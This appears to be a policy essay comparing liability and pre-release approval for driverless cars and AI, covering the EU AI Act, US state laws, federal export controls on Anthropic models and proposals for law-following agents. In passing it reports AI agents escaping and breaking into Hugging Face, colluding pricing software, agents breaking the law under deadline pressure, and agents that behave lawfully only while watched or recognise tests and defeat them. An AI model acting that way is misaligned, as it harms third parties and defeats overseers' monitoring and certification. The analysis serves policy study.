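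Waymo later accepted a similar limit on freeways. In November 2026 it recalled 4,488 robotaxis after its cars entered closed freeway lanes in 11 cases. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways until it has a final fix, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

### Why BMW and Mercedes paused eyes-off driving

Liability can also influence whether companies sell a product at all. Most driver assistance is what engineers call Level 2, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. At Level 3, or "eyes-off" driving, the driver may read or watch a film but has to take over when the car signals. Under the UN standard that European regulators use, the driver has ten seconds to do so, according to JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023). BMW and Mercedes both sold Level 3 systems but have since paused them.

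The columnist Andy Kessler claimed in September 2026 that BMW and Mercedes dropped Level 3 "eyes-off" driving because liability for crashes would pass from the driver to them. The companies gave different reasons. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there was not enough demand to make the feature profitable, according to S&P Global (2026). Mercedes cited middling demand and high production costs, according to Slashdot's *Mercedes Temporarily Scraps Its Level 3 'Eyes-off' Driving Feature*.

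The makers' explanation fits what they were selling. The system cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and for a long time worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant in traffic jams. Motors.al's *BMW 7 Series Drops ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving as Mercedes Builds S-Class Robotaxi* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of up to $1.5 billion to develop a system that can handle highways. At €6,500 each, a maker would have to sell about 200,000 systems to recover that sum, even before paying for the sensors, and a car like the 7 Series takes several years to sell that many.

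The timing also counts against Kessler. Liability was already a known problem when both companies launched their systems, so it doesn't explain why they stopped later, whereas weak sales do. In Germany, a car's keeper is strictly liable for injuries the car causes, and the keeper's insurer normally pays first, whether or not the car was driving itself. The maker can face a claim afterwards if its product was defective, but it doesn't automatically become liable when the driver looks away. Mercedes is also working on a robotaxi, which would have no driver to share the blame. Ford and GM, which face American courts, are still planning eyes-off systems, according to Dealership Guy's *Eyes-off driving dreams are getting a reality check for several major automakers* (2026).

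Kessler may still be partly right. TechInsights lists liability exposure alongside high costs among the reasons that carmakers outside China give for dropping Level 3. Liability also raises costs, because a company that expects to pay for crashes will spend more on backup brakes, sensors and testing, and that spending goes into the price that customers declined to pay. A company could also have good reasons not to tell investors that it feared lawsuits over its own product.

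BMW and Mercedes are moving to Level 2 systems, in which the driver has to watch the road and usually takes most of the blame for a crash. The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* shows that the maker can still owe a share of the damages. But if two systems drive equally well, the one that requires supervision will generally cost its maker less in damages. Liability may therefore encourage companies to keep a human nominally in charge. No published evidence shows how much this incentive influenced BMW or Mercedes, and low demand is enough to explain their decisions.

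### Why nobody can separate the effects of permits and liability

Waymo's low injury rate doesn't show which kind of law produced it. In California the company needs permits, and it can also face lawsuits, recalls and bad publicity. An injury could cost it money through any of these, so its engineers have several reasons to prevent the same crash.

Comparing states doesn't show whether permit requirements make driverless cars safer, because one state's rules can affect cars in another. Waymo faced permit requirements in California but not, until recently, in Texas. It develops its software for the whole fleet, so a change made to satisfy Californian officials may also protect pedestrians in Austin. Similarly, Cruise stopped its cars nationwide after losing one state's permits. If injury rates in California and Texas were identical, permits might have made no difference, or California's might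 have improved safety in both states. Cities in the two states also differ in weather, road layout and human driving.

Waymo's crash record in 2025 also describes the company that lasted, not the average company that regulators allowed onto the road. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020, after the fatal crash in Tempe, and GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis. Permits, liability and investors may all have helped to push them out.

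Comparing violations before and after May 2026, when Texas's new authorisation rule was due to take effect, would not clearly show the rule's effect. Waymo's run without citations began two months before that date, in March, and the summer holidays followed soon after it. By then the company had also updated its software, tested it on the district's buses and come under investigation by two federal agencies.

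## Which approach do current AI laws take?

Most laws written for AI require companies to assess risks, publish safety plans and report accidents, and companies that don't can be fined. Few require a permit before release. California requires Waymo to get permits before its cars can carry passengers, but it doesn't require one for the release of a new chatbot or AI agent. Neither do New York, Illinois or, for most systems, the European Union. People hurt by an AI system have to rely mainly on general liability law.

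| Law or measure | Before harm | After harm | Gated rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, testing, conformity assessment | Fines, removal from the market | Only where an outside body must do the assessment |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Testing, risk reduction, security | Incident reports, fines, restrictions | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None | Compensation for harm from defective products | No |
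| California, New York and Illinois laws | Published safety frameworks; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Incident reports, fines | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Early government access to models | None | Not on paper |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models | Licence for use by foreign nationals | Penalties for unlicensed exports | Yes, for 18 days |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams, outside auditors | None | No |

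### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents*, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that certain other EU safety laws cover. It is also high-risk if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the justice system.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells software for marking school exams must manage the software's risks throughout its life, test its accuracy, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee it. Before the first sale, the software must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For exam software, the company does this check itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. No official has to see the software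 before it is sold, but regulators can later demand the records and order the company to withdraw it.

The EU AI Act lets providers of many high-risk AI systems certify their own compliance, much as American carmakers certify their own cars. The Act comes closer to requiring approval before sale for products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, because an independent, government-approved body also examines the AI.

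None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models have to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce any "systemic" risks and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details, and regulators presume that a developer who follows it is obeying the Act. The Code names four dangers that every such developer must assess:

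- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

If the developer finds a risk unacceptable, it has to restrict the model or hold it back until it has added safeguards. The Code gives outside evaluators a role in the assessment, but the developer sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, whereas an aircraft maker has to meet a limit set by the FAA.

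The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules only on 2 August 2026. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, said that about three weeks later the Commission asked several developers to explain their safety practices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly among them. It is too early to say whether enforcement will change what they do.

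### How well the Act fits AI agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits AI agents badly because it is written for systems with a known purpose and stable risks. An agent that answers email now may later move money. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but whether one is high-risk depends partly on the purpose its maker states. Draft guidelines from May 2026 narrow this loophole. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its maker consistently excludes high-risk uses, and a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if such uses are foreseeable.

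The required qualities are also hard to apply. Accuracy requires a right answer, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and people can reasonably disagree about the result. Robustness, meaning stable behaviour as conditions change, fits better, but the Act describes it mostly in terms of backups and fail-safes, which help when something breaks. Gardhouse and colleagues cite pricing software at German petrol stations that learned to collude and raised margins. A backup would not have prevented this, because nothing had broken.

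The Code of Practice does better because it requires developers to test models with the tools an agent would have. Gardhouse and colleagues expect the Code to work well against a single harmful request, which a filter can refuse, and less well against an agent that gradually adopts bad methods during a long task.

The Act's light treatment of deployers may be a more serious gap. Deployers choose an agent's tools, permissions and instructions, but their main duties regarding a high-risk system's performance are to monitor it and keep logs. Okamoto and colleagues' experiment showed that a single instruction can determine whether an agent obeys the law, and a developer can't test for every such instruction.

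### What Europeans can claim after harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. They don't have to prove that the maker was careless.

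Proving a defect in an AI system could still be very hard, so the directive shifts some of the burden to the maker. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. This gives the AI Act a second means of enforcement, because a company that skipped a required test would find it harder to defend a claim. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so a claimant cannot rely on a breach of them before then.

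Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, property damage or the loss of data they don't use professionally. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a German company instead of Hugging Face, that company could not have claimed under it.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault, such as a claim against a careless deployer. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims depend on each country's law. Jahangir reports that since AI agents escaped in 2026, several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, have said that the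 law has gaps. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

National courts can sometimes hold AI companies liable without an AI-specific law. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google could not avoid liability by arguing that users know they should check what an AI tells them.

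### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers.

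New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires a published framework, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is similar, but it also requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. It is the first state law to require them, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

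None of these laws lets a state official stop a release. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been a rule about the model itself, but it was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

The remaining requirements are mostly paperwork. SB 53 goes a little further by prohibiting developers from violating their own frameworks. If a company has promised not to release a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, the state can enforce that promise. But the company wrote the promise and can change it if it publishes its reasons. A cautious legal department might prefer a vague framework that is hard to violate.

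The EU has more rules about how a system behaves. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and bans some uses. The Product Liability Directive deals only with whether the product was safe enough.

Paperwork can still prevent harm if it gives officials information they would otherwise lack. California might have suspended Cruise sooner if it had known immediately that the car had dragged the woman. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have proved insufficient, and wants mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and more information about how companies use models internally.

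### Fines compared with revenue

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company these rules cover, with $500 million in revenue, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion. The AI Act lets regulators fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For the company with $20 billion, the limit is $600 million.

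A single state fine therefore can't do much to deter a large developer. If skipping a safety evaluation saved $5 million, a $1 million fine would not make the evaluation worth doing, even if the state caught every violation. Publicity, or a lawsuit that used the violation as evidence, might deter more. The European limit is large enough to outweigh such savings, if the AI Office is willing to impose fines near it.

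### Does Washington license AI models?

The federal government has no comparable statute and relies on an executive order, export controls and voluntary promises. President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs the National Security Agency to decide, with the help of classified tests, whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in the section that sets out this process authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

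That disclaimer was already in an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days for review. The White House cancelled the signing in May with about three hours' notice (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly warned that a voluntary system could become a licensing system.

Ten days after Trump signed the final version, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week. It responded to the controls by switching off both models for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations, Stratfor reports. The department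 withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). By 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide again (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners at first. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

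Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) sets out his argument in full. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, focuses on what the public still doesn't know about the system. Some on the right agree with his description. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the order in June as an involuntary approval regime.

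For 18 days, foreign use of Anthropic's two models required a license. In withdrawing the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "a license is no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But the requirement applied to one company and came after Fable 5 went on sale, so it was more like the FAA grounding an aircraft than certifying one.

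The release of GPT-5.6 is closer to approval in advance, because OpenAI delayed general release until the government agreed, although the order did not require it to wait. OpenAI may have shared the government's security concerns, or wanted to stay on good terms with a customer. But two weeks earlier a competitor had lost its best products overnight, which Conner sees as an implicit threat to every developer. If Conner is right, the voluntary review works through deterrence, and losing a leading model for 18 days could easily cost more than a $1 million fine.

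An ordinary licensing law also tells applicants what they have to prove and usually lets them appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Without the framework, outsiders can't tell which models it covers or whether later releases had to wait for approval. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but two cases in one month don't establish that every advanced model now needs permission.

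The secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the export controls were retaliation. Conner accepts that the controls may have been legitimate, but points out that a president with this power could delay one company's model and let a rival's through. Kristian Stout, quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, welcomed the order for not demanding a "federal permission slip" for every model, but warned that the review could turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies.

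The government would have become involved even if it had set no rules. Before Trump signed the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that without one, officials would still get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. They predicted that a White House under pressure would then overreact to the first serious threat. The export controls look much like that predicted overreaction, even though the order was in place by then. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute (*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026)). Conner proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

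The White House has since added an accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary, but a company that publicly broke its commitments might face a claim for misleading the public, like the one in California's suit against OpenAI.

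Neither the order nor the accord replaces the state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, the administration tried to override state AI laws it considered too restrictive, but the June order does not address the subject, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes.

### The case for putting liability first

In *The case for AI liability*, Gabriel Weil (2025) argues that disagreement about AI's dangers is itself a reason to prefer liability. Rules set in advance cost money from the start, so legislators have to agree on how large the risks are and how much to spend on reducing them. Weil thinks opinion on AI is so divided that legislators are likely to make the rules much too weak or much too strict. An approval agency has the same difficulty, because it has to decide which risks are acceptable. Under liability, nobody has to settle the question beforehand. A developer that believes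 its system is safe can release it, and pays if it is wrong.

Weil adds that liability protects strangers as well as users. Someone whose identity an agent stole, like the pedestrian hit by the delivery robot, is not a customer and so cannot switch to a competitor.

Negligence law may not be enough, because courts ask narrow questions. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver could have used a lighter car. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used established safety methods, but not whether it should have built the system at all.

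Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to deal with part of this problem. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities through phishing emails and hides the theft. At present the victims might have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, which may be impossible. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct. If the tort requires a particular state of mind, the court would presume the agent had it if the same behaviour by a person would support that inference, unless the developer could rebut the presumption.

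This would fill a gap without requiring a forecast of AI's overall danger. The argument from disagreement is weaker for catastrophes. Weil's punitive damages would require a jury to estimate the risk of catastrophe, so experts would have the same dispute in court. Legislators who can't agree on the risk may also struggle to agree on strict liability.

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, objects that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers. Weil answers that strict liability sets no requirements, so companies would not face a patchwork of them. That is mostly right, although states could still differ on whom to hold liable and for how much.

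### The case for putting approval first

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue that controls after the fact have failed because the people AI has harmed, often the most vulnerable, have had little chance of redress. They would require developers to show, before releasing a high-risk system, that it is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, suitable for its purpose and open to correction.

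An ex ante mandate would mainly move the burden of proof from the victim to the company. The argument for this is strong when software screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. A rejected applicant may never find out that software made the decision, let alone that it was biased, so a lawsuit is unlikely. A regulator could run the same thousand applications through the software before anyone used it.

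It is much less clear what the developer of a general-purpose model would have to show, since nobody can prove that a model is accurate or suitable for every use. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that developers update their models almost weekly, so an approval could soon apply to a model that nobody uses anymore. It recommends overseeing the company as a whole, including the models it uses only internally.

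Weil objects that a company has little reason to keep improving safety once it has approval. This is a fair criticism of a one-off certificate, but less so of a permit like Cruise's, which mattered most after it was granted, because the state could revoke it.

### The case for both

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks choosing between liability and regulation is a mistake. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he responds to investors such as Joe Lonsdale, who want AI companies to be liable for harm and treat this as a reason not to regulate them. Marcus agrees that the companies should be liable but sees no reason why this should rule out regulation, since commercial aviation has both.

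Marcus had a similar argument with Senator Josh Hawley at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley suspected that the industry would capture any new agency and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that nobody knew how existing laws applied to AI. Hawley asked whether lawsuits would be slower than Congress. By September 2026 Hawley supported both liability and regulation, and Congress was still considering bills on frontier AI.

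The theory of joint use supports Marcus, provided that companies that follow the rules can still be liable. But the comparison with aviation shows only that rules and liability can coexist, not how strict either should be for AI, whose failures are much harder to predict than an aircraft's.

Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official whom Marcus quotes, says other powerful industries have standards, verification, incident reporting and liability. Of these four, US AI law is furthest along on incident reporting. Verification has barely begun, and Illinois's audits won't start until 2028.

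### Building agents to obey the law

All these proposals act on companies. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose also putting legal duties on the agent itself, by requiring developers to build agents that refuse illegal acts even when users request them. They worry that there will otherwise be a market for "AI henchmen", which do what their users ask whether or not it is legal.

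In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains that the duty would give the agent legal obligations but none of a person's rights. People and companies would remain liable for what the agent did. For high-stakes uses, especially in government, someone would have to certify before deployment that the agent follows the law. Courts could also treat contracts made through an unlawful agent as void. The proposal combines a design mandate and certification before deployment with liability after harm.

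Hernandez Delgado considers the legal side the easier part. Spanish law already recognises bodies that are not legal persons but have their own assets and can be fined, such as investment funds. An AI agent could have a similar pool of money to compensate its victims, but this would deter the agent only if it minded losing the money. Weil has drafted a scheme that offers the agent a reward instead. Trusted people would promise the agent something it had asked for, and make a binding contract with whoever wanted the work done. For this to work, the agent would still have to want something and believe the promise.

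The technical objections are more serious. An agent that follows the letter of the law may look for the closest legal alternative to a prohibited act, much as companies do with tax rules. An agent that follows the spirit of the law has to judge what each rule is for, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the disputes about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. But an agent that reliably obeyed even the letter of the law would not have broken into Hugging Face, so the proposal still has value, though less than it would without these problems.

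A more basic problem, which O'Keefe and colleagues accept, is that developers don't yet know how to make agents obey the law reliably. Even an explicit instruction to follow the law did not fully work on most of Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing assistants when they faced an urgent deadline. Hernandez Delgado also fears "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while watched and breaks it later. The suggested remedies are a standard test for such changes in behaviour, training that makes lawful conduct part of how the model describes itself, and monitoring after release. An agent that recognises tests could defeat the standard test, so certification would depend heavily on the monitoring.
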